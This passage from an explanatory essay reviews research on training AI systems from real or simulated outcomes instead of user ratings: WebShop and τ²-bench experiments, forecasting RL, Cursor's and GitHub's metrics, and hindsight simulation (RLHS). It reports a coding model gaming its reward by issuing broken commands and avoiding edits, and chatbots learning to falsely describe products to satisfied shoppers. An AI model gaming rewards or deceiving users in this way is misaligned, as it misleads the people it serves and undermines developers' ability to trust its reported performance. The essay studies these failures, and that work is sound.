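| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The customer's explicit verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement after hearing the customer | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14 |

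No failed attempt received a positive explicit verdict, but explicit verdicts were so rare that each run learned from at most seven attempts, and two of the five runs barely improved. Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then got worse. Kongsilp also ran five year-long runs in which the model judged itself after hearing from the customer. Their final scores averaged 5, compared with 61 for a run that learned from true outcomes.

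Kongsilp then built a second small model to act as a judge. It read the customer's request, words and next move but never saw the result, and the shopping model's training could not alter it. With customers who reacted plainly, runs using the judge's first version averaged 40 after two weeks, compared with 62 for runs that learned from true outcomes.

The next set of customers behaved more like real people, and some politely gave up. One asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second version of the judge gave this reaction the top score. In three of the five runs, the model learned from between one and three such exchanges on the first night. Its scores fell to 0–3 the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

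A third version scored a customer's reaction only if it contained a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it wrongly counted 1.0% of cases where the customer gave up or complained politely as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also missed more real approval, recognizing 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the second version.

After two weeks, four of the five runs with this judge scored 53–60, close to the 63 that true outcomes produced. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to 9–22. At most 10% of their lessons were failures, but they learned only about two lessons a day, while the runs with true outcomes learned at least 20. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, although some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp suggests testing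 this by limiting a true-outcome run to two lessons a day.

### Customers who couldn't see the result

WebShop's customers always knew whether the model had bought the right thing. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database the customer can't see. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer replied "C'est parfait" and thanked it. The judge correctly read this as satisfaction, so the failed attempt became an example for the model to learn from.

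In this experiment, 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned from them for 30 days went from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4%. Learning from true outcomes also lowered the overall score, to 13%, perhaps because most of those lessons came from airline tasks and the model got worse at the others. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. The contrast was much clearer on the airline tasks, where learning from true outcomes raised the score from 28% to 35% and learning from reactions lowered it from 25% to 2%.

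Interpreting the customers' reactions better would not have fixed this, because the customers did not know about the failure and so could not express it. Someone who thanks a chatbot for pension advice is in the same position.

Among the 97 WebShop runs that learned at least one lesson in their first two weeks, those that drew a larger share of their lessons from failures tended to finish with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, since a collapsed model produces mostly failures to learn from. The first night gives a cleaner comparison because every run started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a separate judge learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven finished with scores of 0–3. Only one of the other 13 finished below 28, and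 that run never learned anything.

These results may not carry over to commercial chatbots. In WebShop, the models mostly learned to finish a purchase. They bought something in 19% of test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but the purchases did not match the requests any better. A "collapsed" model was one that had stopped buying. The experiment therefore shows how politeness can lead a model to give up, but it is weaker evidence about subtle factual errors.

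The models were also tiny, and a few bad lessons may do less harm to larger ones. All the customers were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop ones. The third judge also had an advantage there, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second one fail and gave it a labelling guide with an example almost identical to the loafer customer's farewell. Kongsilp tested the models regularly but redeployed them whatever the results, whereas a company could withhold a model that had got worse.

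Kongsilp proposes that future systems learn from what customers do, such as returning an item, editing a draft or cancelling a booking. Customers may be polite even when a purchase fails, so their actions can reveal failures that their comments hide.

### Learning from events that have already happened

Outcomes take time to appear, but a developer can avoid the wait by asking a model about events that happened after its training data ends. Suppose the data ends in June and it is now December. The developer can ask whether a certain bill will pass by September, show the model only news from before July, and score its forecast immediately because the outcome is already known.

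Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. For each question, a model with 14 billion parameters read earlier news headlines and gave a probability $p$. Its reward was

$$R=-(p-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event's true chance is $q$, the average reward is

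$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2=-(p-q)^2-q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the model does best by stating $p=q$. Sounding convincing doesn't help, because the calculation doesn't include anyone's impression of the answer.

The researchers tested the trained model on 1,265 later questions. Its average squared error was 0.190 when they combined seven forecasts per question, compared with 0.215 for a single forecast before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Always answering 50% would have given 0.25. Polymarket's prices had a lower error than any of the models, at 0.151.

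A standard training algorithm produced overconfident forecasts even though the scoring rule rewarded honest ones. Of the forecasts, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. The algorithm rescales the rewards on each question, which shrinks the heavy penalty for a confident mistake. Removing the rescaling mostly fixed the overconfidence, but some answers then became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for that.

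In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues generated 5,120 training questions from news reports, whose outcomes appeared days or weeks after the forecast date. A separate AI used later news to decide what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. On 293 questions written by people, training cut the error of Qwen3-32B from 0.247 to 0.179. A version of Qwen3 with seven times as many parameters had an error of 0.211.

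In both of those experiments, someone else chose what the model read. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model search the web itself while it trained on 2,113 resolved questions, and filtered out pages that could reveal the answer. The gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often events happened fell by 31%. Its squared error of 0.254 was marginally better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model, though always answering 50% would have beaten both. The task was difficult because the researchers excluded questions that were nearly settled according to betting-market prices, and hid the prices for the rest. Those prices scored 0.189.

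Developers can also wait for outcomes and train on them, if the wait is short. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts a model every evening to forecast the next day's events, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The system stores the forecasts, looks up the results a day later and uses them to update the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

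This research is hard to apply to advice mainly because a forecast usually doesn't affect the event, whereas advice can. Once a bill has passed or failed, the developer can score any probability the model might have given. When someone follows a chatbot's advice about a sore back, the developer can at best learn what happened next, not what would have happened after a different answer. Past records help only if they cover people who did different things for reasons unrelated to how ill they were. A model could still learn from resolved forecasting questions to be less confident when evidence is weak, but these experiments tested only forecasting.

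### Products that use later measures

Programming tools offer some of the clearest commercial examples, because a company can see what happens to the code. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its model Composer on users' responses and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that in a live comparison this made edits 2.28% more likely to persist in users' code and dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less common. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so the company can correct the same version that made the mistake. However, feedback this quick won't reveal bugs that take longer to appear, such as one that occurs only on 29 February.

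*The road to better completions* explains that GitHub had optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the share of suggestions that programmers accept. This immediate measure could favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub began to measure how much of the accepted text programmers kept. It reports a 20% increase in the amount kept. GitHub says it uses this measure in live tests of new models, but doesn't say that it rewards models for it directly.

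Both companies' measures are harder to satisfy than a thumbs-up, since programmers delete code that doesn't work. But, like the count of reverts in the study by He and colleagues, they miss faults that nobody has found.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks from large numbers of people to train a model that rewrites advertisers' text. The researchers paired past ads that differed only in their wording, treated the version with more clicks per view as the preferred one, and trained a reward model on these pairs. Because the picture and target audience were the same within each pair, they could attribute the difference in clicks to the wording. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers in early 2024, those who had the new model received 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had a model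 trained only to imitate good ads.

Advertisers ultimately want purchases, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare and noisy. If one view in 100 leads to a click and one click in 50 leads to a purchase, a test needs about 50 times as many views to detect the same percentage change in purchases as in clicks. However, an exaggerated claim may attract clicks from people who then leave without buying. The reported gain is in clicks, the measure used in training, so we can't tell from it whether customers bought more or liked what they bought.

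### Customers who leave without saying anything

Many users give no sign of whether an answer helped them. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin, its customer-support agent, resolves. *Was that helpful?* (Ribeiro, 2025) reports that a conversation counts as an "assumed resolution" if the customer leaves without giving feedback or reaching a human agent. These conversations include customers who gave up as well as those who got their answer.

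Suppose Fin handles 100 conversations and fails in 30 of them. Ten of those 30 customers complain and the other 20 leave quietly. If the company counts everyone who didn't complain as a success, it records 90 successes, of which 20 (22%) are really failures. It could count only the customers who confirm they got help, but then it would have far fewer examples, as Kongsilp's strictest judge did. Those examples would also overrepresent people who like to comment and problems whose solutions are easy to recognise.

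Waiting for customers to come back helps only if the company can connect the new contact to the earlier one. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post on Intercom's user forum, says that Intercom cancels the charge when a customer reopens the same conversation, but that this misses someone who emails the support team three days later.

Intercom also says it is building a version of Fin that learns from every successful resolution, which it describes as moments when Fin resolves an issue "clearly and completely". That wording might exclude conversations that customers leave without responding, which would be a sensible precaution.

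### Many causes and few outcomes

Even when outcomes are recorded, training on them can penalise truthful answers. Suppose a store's chatbot misleads 10% of the people who buy televisions. Of those it misleads, 15% return the set, while 5% of the other buyers return theirs because of a scratched screen or a change of mind. If the developer penalises the chatbot after every return, three-quarters of the penalties will be for conversations in which it told the truth.

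The developer can still learn from averages. If it randomly gave shoppers one of two versions of the chatbot, and their true return rates were 5% and 15%, about 140 buyers of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. But the developer would learn only which version was worse, not which sentence caused the extra returns. To isolate the sentence, it would have to vary that sentence while keeping the rest of the conversation the same, as Meta's researchers could do with ads, but few conversations are similar enough to allow this.

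Chance adds noise even when the cause is clear. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% is better than one of 50%, but the 50% forecast receives the higher reward whenever the event fails to happen. Training therefore pushes in the wrong direction three times out of ten. The better forecast's average lead reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 80 such events.

One way to reduce this noise is to replace outcomes with expert or collective judgement. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that training on market prices for unresolved events worked better than training on single outcomes. A price of 70 cents gives more information about how likely an event is than a yes or no. But the two experiments also used different questions and gave the model different background information, which may explain some of the difference in results.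 A market price is also a judgement made before the outcome is known, so a model that learns from it can learn the traders' mistakes.

Outcomes that take decades, like those of pension advice, can't guide today's training unless people in the past made similar choices and someone recorded the results. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction faces the same problem over a shorter period. Developers therefore have to use an early measure that usually accompanies the result they want. Once training rewards that measure, though, the model may find ways to raise it without improving the result.

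Cursor's Composer model learned to exploit its reward, even though the company learns from real users within hours. Composer sometimes produces invalid commands, and Cursor originally discarded those examples from training. The model learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward both times.

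Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulations, because people trying to get work done notice when a model stops helping. That seems right for these two cases, and the company caught the second by monitoring how often the model edited code. The argument is weaker for a model that learns to give answers whose faults appear only after the measurement ends. The edit rate would look normal, the code would still be in place, and users would have no reason to complain yet.

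## Does showing raters a simulated outcome make models more honest?

Real outcomes can take years to appear, so a developer might show raters simulated ones instead. In January 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed doing this through *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). RLHS replaces the rater's forecast, which a chatbot can inflate, with an outcome from a *world model*, which predicts or simulates what would follow from an action. The rater then gives a *hindsight rating*, a judgement made after seeing a real or simulated consequence.

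### How the method works

In the shopping version, where only the chatbot can see the product table, the shopper is also a language model with instructions to find a product that has a certain feature. Each training example has four steps:

1. The chatbot answers the shopper's questions about three products.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or leaves with nothing.
3. The world model produces the outcome, such as whether the product has the required feature.
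4. The shopper compares the service with that of a second store's chatbot and picks the better one.

The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons in the usual way. Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step.

In the television example, the first store's chatbot falsely says that sets A and C are 8K, while the second store's chatbot admits that none of its sets is. If the shopper has to choose immediately, the first store seems better because it appears to have the right product. When judging with hindsight, the shopper has bought set A from the first store and learned that it isn't 8K. The shopper bought nothing from the second store and has nothing to regret, so the second store now seems better.

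The trained models behaved accordingly. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had claimed there were two 8K sets, while the one trained with hindsight said there were none.

Liang and colleagues tested two versions of hindsight. With *partial hindsight*, raters learn only limited information, such as whether the product they bought meets their requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, they see everything.

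### Why exaggeration stops paying

Liang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing two ways to value a conversation. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, including whether the television is 8K, and let $z$ be the user's state of mind after talking to the chatbot. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the benefit the user can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on $z$. The *foresight value* is

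$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],$$

where $b(\cdot\mid z)$ gives the probabilities that the user assigns to the possible states. This is how well the user expects things to go. The *hindsight value* is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big],$$

where the probabilities $P_W$ come from the world model instead.

The chatbot can influence the foresight value by changing what the user does or what the user expects to result. It can influence the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

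Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If a false claim leaves the shopper 90% sure that set A is 8K, the foresight value of buying it is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, which is higher than the 0 from an honest answer and no purchase. If the world model gives set A only a 5% chance of being 8K, the hindsight value is $0.05-0.95=-0.9$, so the honest answer scores higher. Making the shopper 99% sure would raise the foresight value to 0.98 but leave the hindsight value at −0.9.

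This works only if the world model doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. If its prompt included the conversation, it might treat a confident claim that the television was 8K as fact. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

However, the rater still sees the conversation, so a charming manner could earn some extra approval. Training also still rewards the chatbot for persuading people, but now for persuading them to do things that the world model predicts will go well.

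### What the theorem assumes

The paper's appendix contains a theorem about how far ahead a rater needs to see. It divides the future into steps and discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$, less than 1, for each step of delay. The reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences. The rater doesn't always pick the better result but is more likely to do so when the difference is large, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that the rater prefers result $o$ to result $o'$ then lies within the range

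$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[R(o)-R(o')\pm\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right]\right),$$

where $R$ is the total discounted reward, $\beta$ measures how sensitive the rater is to differences, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.

The term after the ± sign is the most that the unseen future could matter. It equals $\gamma^{N+1}$ times the largest possible difference between two results. With $\gamma=0.9$, this multiplier is 31% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. For a pension with yearly steps and $\gamma=0.97$, it is 83% after five years, so a short simulation guarantees very little.

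The theorem covers only the error from stopping too early, not errors in the simulated consequences. It also assumes that people judge correctly how good the consequences were, which Liang and colleagues state explicitly in the first version of the paper. That assumption is reasonable for a television's resolution but less so for a pension fund whose statements always show a healthy gain.

### Results with simulated customers

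The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In every task, a customer chose among three options, each with eight features, such as a television's screen type or a restaurant's wine list. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. The larger Llama-3.1-70B was used as the customer, the rater and, in the main experiments, the world model. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and set aside 1,200 test cases.

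They measured *true utility*, meaning how well the outcome served the customer, separately from satisfaction. A customer who chooses nothing scores 0, and one whose choice fails the requirement scores −1. If the choice meets the requirement, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

In one test case, a customer wanted the cheapest 8K set. Set A was 8K and cost $1,860, set B cost $1,010 but had no stated resolution, and set C was 8K and cost $1,438. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings described set B as 8K, and the customer bought it, which scored −1. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended set C, which scores 1. Buying set A would have scored $1438/1860$, about 0.77.

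The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. PPO trains the model using a reward model fitted to the comparisons, while DPO trains it on the comparisons directly. Satisfaction and true utility both run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | What the rater learned | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
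| DPO | Nothing | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate ratings were very satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The best possible score is 0 when no product is suitable, so the scores of around 0.2 with hindsight are better than they may look.

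Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern on the restaurant and course tasks. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training with hindsight substantially raised it.

### The study with real people

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online to try two shopping chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and one with partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used one chatbot and ten used the other. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

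| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbots' end-of-chat ratings were nearly identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to choose the more honest one. The result is also reassuring for developers who worry that honesty will make a chatbot unpopular, because people liked the honest chatbot about as much as the other one before they knew the outcome, and much more afterwards.

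Immediate ratings were a better guide to true utility when the chatbot was honest. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to get higher true utility from it, but ratings of the other chatbot were not significantly related to true utility.

In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues also report that hindsight training cut the rate of false statements from 80% to zero. But they tested only ten scenarios, and people in the same scenario read the same answers because the chatbots' replies were written in advance. The significance tests treat all 200 participants as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Participants were also spending imaginary money, although that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference between the chatbots.

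### Truthfulness outside the shop

Training on shopping conversations also changed how Llama-3-8B performed on general tests of truthfulness. HaluEval tests whether a model can detect invented information in an answer, and random guessing would be right half the time.

| Test | Before training | Immediate ratings | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
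| HaluEval, summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on invented information | 44% | 43% | 50% |

The hindsight-trained model also did better on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Hindsight training only slightly lowered a measure of how much the model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, from 68.5% to 66.7%, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 70.0%.

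These results suggest that learning to mislead shoppers can make a model less reliable elsewhere, and that learning to be honest with them can help a little. On HaluEval's question-answering and summary tests, hindsight training gained only one or two points over the original model, so most of the gap between the two training methods comes from the harm done by training on immediate ratings. The clearest improvement was on TrustLLM's question-answering test, where accuracy rose from 41% to 52%. The researchers don't report how much these scores would vary if they repeated the training.

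### What partial hindsight can't reveal

A hindsight-trained chatbot can still mislead people who see the outcome. In one failure, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot said that only A was suitable, so the shopper paid $180 too much.

The chatbot's statement was false, though Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information. Partial hindsight had removed the error that customers discover, but it couldn't expose this one because the shopper received a dishwasher that met the requirement and never learned about model B. The true utility was $770/950$, or 0.81, much better than the −1 that resulted when the other chatbot recommended a third dishwasher whose racks might not adjust at all.

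The same thing could happen with a pension. A saver who sees a simulated final balance of $28,000 may be pleased with the advice unless the simulator also shows the $37,000 that a cheaper fund would have paid. To catch this kind of error, raters need to see the results of choices they didn't make.

### How much the simulator had to know

In the shopping experiments, the right answer was always on record. The first version of the paper says the system gives the rater "ground truth information" about the outcome. The later version says a world model simulates the outcome, but determining whether a television in the table is 8K requires little prediction. The outcome also depended on one purchase, and raters learned it immediately and could easily connect it with what the chatbot had said.

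Liang and colleagues did test a weaker simulator. When Llama-2-7B served as its own world model, it simulated outcomes less accurately, but PPO training still produced a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger world model. The method can evidently tolerate some mistakes. But those mistakes were about facts in a product table, so the result doesn't show that a small model could predict whether an exercise will heal someone's back.

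Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with many stages and complicated causes will need more elaborate simulations. Some harms that worry other researchers are of this kind. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training should account for slow effects such as the loss of thinking skills and weaker social ties. A world model would have to predict years of someone's life to simulate these effects.

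The results also depend on how closely the simulated users resemble people. In a separate check on ten shopping scenarios, Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but they would happen about one time in twenty even if the true rate of agreement were only 74%.

Some users are harder to simulate than a shopper with an explicit requirement, such as 8K resolution. A programmer, for example, may never have put their preferences into words. *TellOnce* (2026) tested simulated users against 357 corrections that five AI researchers had given to coding agents, and the simulated users identified the preference behind a correction about two-thirds of the time.

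### When the simulator shares the chatbot's mistake

Hindsight training can strengthen a mistake that the chatbot shares with its world model. In the back-pain example, both might have learned from popular websites that the exercise helps. The world model might then predict that 85% of people will recover with the exercise and 80% with rest, when the true figures are 70% and 80%. Simulated patients who follow the chatbot's advice would do slightly better than those who rest, so raters would reward the chatbot for recommending the exercise.

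More generally, let $u(a)$ be the true value to the user of taking action $a$, and let $e(a)$ be the amount by which the world model overestimates it. Training rewards the chatbot for getting users to take actions with a high value of

$$u(a)+e(a).$$

In the example, $u$ is 0.70 for the exercise and 0.80 for rest, while $e$ is 0.15 for the exercise and 0 for rest. Liang and colleagues argue correctly that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, because nothing it says can change $e$. But the chatbot can still choose which action to recommend, and training will favour actions whose value the world model overestimates.

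The television case was different because the chatbot had been given the correct resolution and claimed something else. Hindsight simulation can remove the incentive for that kind of dishonesty, even if the chatbot's own network acts as the simulator, because it brings the advice closer to what the network predicts will happen. Where those predictions are wrong, the chatbot gives bad advice but doesn't misrepresent anything it could have predicted.

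A separately built simulator would help if it made different mistakes. But many models learn from much the same text, so the second simulator may well repeat the same popular claim about back pain.

Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as world models become more accurate. That seems right where better models make fewer errors overall, but there would still be a problem if training steered the chatbot towards the errors they still made.

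### Training can seek out a simulator's errors

Direct evidence of this comes from *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose better ways of training other language models. Testing one proposal could take about 45 hours on an advanced chip, and training required scores for tens of thousands of proposals. The researchers therefore had GPT-6 Sol predict how much each proposal would help, based on records of 100 real experiments, and used those predictions as the reward.

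At first, when given two proposals that the researchers had tested, the predictor ranked the better one higher 72% of the time. As training went on, Qwen began to make different kinds of proposals. By step 128 the predictor was right only 37% of the time, so it was more likely to reward the worse proposal.

In one case, the predictor predicted that a change to one model family's training procedure would help, but it did considerable harm. By step 64, that change made up 79% of Qwen's training proposals for the family, up from 30%. The predictor had stayed the same, but training had led Qwen to make more of the proposals that the predictor overrated.

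Lin and colleagues kept the predictor useful by periodically running real experiments on the proposals it rated highest and adding the results to its records. Its ranking accuracy then stayed between 61% and 69%, and the harmful change fell to 8% of proposals for that family. The main results required only 200 real experiments, including the original 100. When they instead tested randomly chosen proposals, the trained model's average improvement in the main set of tests was about a third smaller.

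A developer could do something similar with hindsight simulation by checking the real results of the advice that the simulator rates highest. A store could look up whether customers returned the televisions its chatbot recommended. Checking the back exercise would take a trial with several hundred people, but a developer would need such trials only for advice that training was starting to favour.

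### Why truthful feedback can still spoil a simulator

Another way to improve a simulator is to train it on what really happened. If exact probabilities are hard to measure, a developer might show a judge two possible outcomes and ask which is closer to the real one. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can make an accurate simulator worse, even if the judge is always truthful.

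Suppose half of the patients given a treatment recover fully and the other half get worse. The judge compares two possible outcomes by asking which is closer to what happened to a particular patient. "Partial recovery" beats "full recovery" whenever the patient got worse, and it beats "worse" whenever the patient recovered fully, so it wins half of its comparisons against each. "Full recovery" and "worse" also split their comparisons evenly. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives all three outcomes the same probability. The simulator learns to predict partial recovery for a third of patients, although none recover partly, and more comparisons would not correct this error.

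Shi and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulated robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle. They ran 80 variations of each push, with different friction, delays and distances, to find the true probability of each of 12 outcomes. A small language model had already learned to predict these probabilities well, but after training on a truthful judge's comparisons, it gave 33–43% of its probability to outcomes that none of the 80 variations had produced.

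The model's most likely outcome was still correct about 94% of the time, so a developer who checked only that would have noticed little. But in more than a third of cases, a simulator that draws outcomes at random from the model would have shown raters something that never happens.

The distorted model often overestimated the danger, and the robot wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. When the researchers removed physically impossible outcomes, the loss from such decisions was small on average, though the model still chose somewhat worse pushes.

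The distortion comes from the formula used to fit the comparisons. When Shi and colleagues used a formula that accounted for the judge's rule, the model learned from the same comparisons without the distortion. In the treatment example, such a formula would count a win for "partial recovery" only as evidence that it was the less bad of two wrong answers. But developers can't always state a human judge's rule so exactly.

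These results come from one small model and one task. They don't undermine the shopping experiments, because Liang and colleagues used ready-made language models as simulators without training them on comparisons.

Developers can avoid both problems if they can compute outcomes exactly. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), a program tried every available command in a copy of a text-based game and showed the results to Jev, an AI system that chose the next move. At steps where a wrong command looked tempting, Jev's accuracy rose from 36% to 79%. Even with perfect information about the next step, it still chose the tempting command 21% of the time. *ReLiveGym* (2026) avoids inventing outcomes by replaying real events over several weeks and telling agents each day how their earlier commitments turned out.

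### Longer chains of consequences

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies consequences that take weeks to appear by having an AI run a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. If the AI delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant may cut its orders weeks later. If the AI runs out of stock, the sales records don't show how much more people would have bought.

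Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a simple restocking rule. The AI noted a link between falling orders and earlier shortfalls in only 69 of the 323 simulated quarters in which short deliveries could drive customers away. In only 12 of those 69, it also protected all six business customers from further shortfalls within three days of the note. An AI rater might have the same difficulty connecting a simulated outcome with the advice that caused it, especially if several weeks and many other decisions separated them.

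Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B on delayed results. They restored the business to a morning late in a quarter that another AI had already played, and had Qwen finish the quarter four times. All four attempts had the same history and the same later chance events, so differences in profit came from Qwen's decisions. Qwen earned a reward only if it finished with more profit than the original AI had.

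Bansal and colleagues tested the model on a business it had never seen, for 12 quarters before training and 12 after. After training, it protected customers much more consistently, withdrawing protection 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one. The average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the difference of $1,489 had a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance.

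The study didn't measure honesty, because the AI was running a business, not advising anyone. It does show that training on simulated consequences can change behaviour in a much more complicated setting than the television shop, and that a simulation can miss part of the problem. The trained Qwen model kept its promises to customers by spending $11,868 a quarter on emergency supplies, nearly three times as much as GPT-6 Astra, largely because Qwen held too little stock. It had practised only the last 5 to 30 days of each quarter, and Bansal and colleagues suggest starting the practice earlier.

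## Does punishing discovered errors teach honesty or concealment?

When a developer finds out that a chatbot has described ordinary televisions as 8K, the obvious remedy is to penalise those answers and retrain the model. The false claim and the complaints about it should then become rarer, but this could happen either because the model has become more truthful or because it has learned which false claims people discover.

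### When retraining is enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, has described conditions under which retraining should work well. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average performance over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain. A system that starts making mistakes does some damage, but the developer corrects it before the damage adds up.

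To make this precise, let $y_t$ be the decision the system makes at step $t$, and $y_t^*$ the one that a well-behaved system would make. Let $U_t(y)$ be how well things should turn out if the system chooses $y$ at step $t$ and behaves well ever after. Over $T$ decisions, the system's mistakes cost

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can cost. Let $k$ be the *latency*, the delay between a decision and the retraining that can take its results into account, measured in decisions. Christiano argues that steady retraining can keep the total cost within the order of

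$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

Because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average cost per decision falls towards zero as the system learns.

This example ignores constant factors and uses 10,000 decisions, so $\sqrt{T}$ is 100. With a latency of 10 decisions, the bound on the total is $1{,}000\rho$, or an average of $0.1\rho$ per decision. With a latency of 100, the bound guarantees nothing, because it rises to $10{,}000\rho$, the total if the system made the worst possible choice every time. In general, the bound is informative only when $T$ is larger than $k^2$.

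The bound therefore offers little protection when advice takes a long time to prove wrong. If each day's advice counts as one decision and the results of a back exercise take 30 days to reach the training data, the bound guarantees nothing for the first 900 days. For pension advice that takes 30 years to prove wrong, it guarantees nothing for more than 300,000 years. The system might still do well in the meantime.

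The argument also assumes that the developer can score each decision correctly once its results are known. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the true values, because some of them depend on facts that people learn only years later. He would settle for a system that does as well as anyone could expect on the evidence available. But an error that nobody discovers gets no penalty, however often the developer retrains the system.

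Mathematicians have proved the $\sqrt{T}$ result only for convex learning problems, which have no dead ends where training can get stuck. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem. Christiano expects something similar to hold there if training can find the well-behaved model about as easily as a badly behaved one, but he has no proof. Finally, the system must be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources before the developer can react. A store's chatbot easily meets this last condition, so its main problem is the scoring.

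### How corrections could teach concealment

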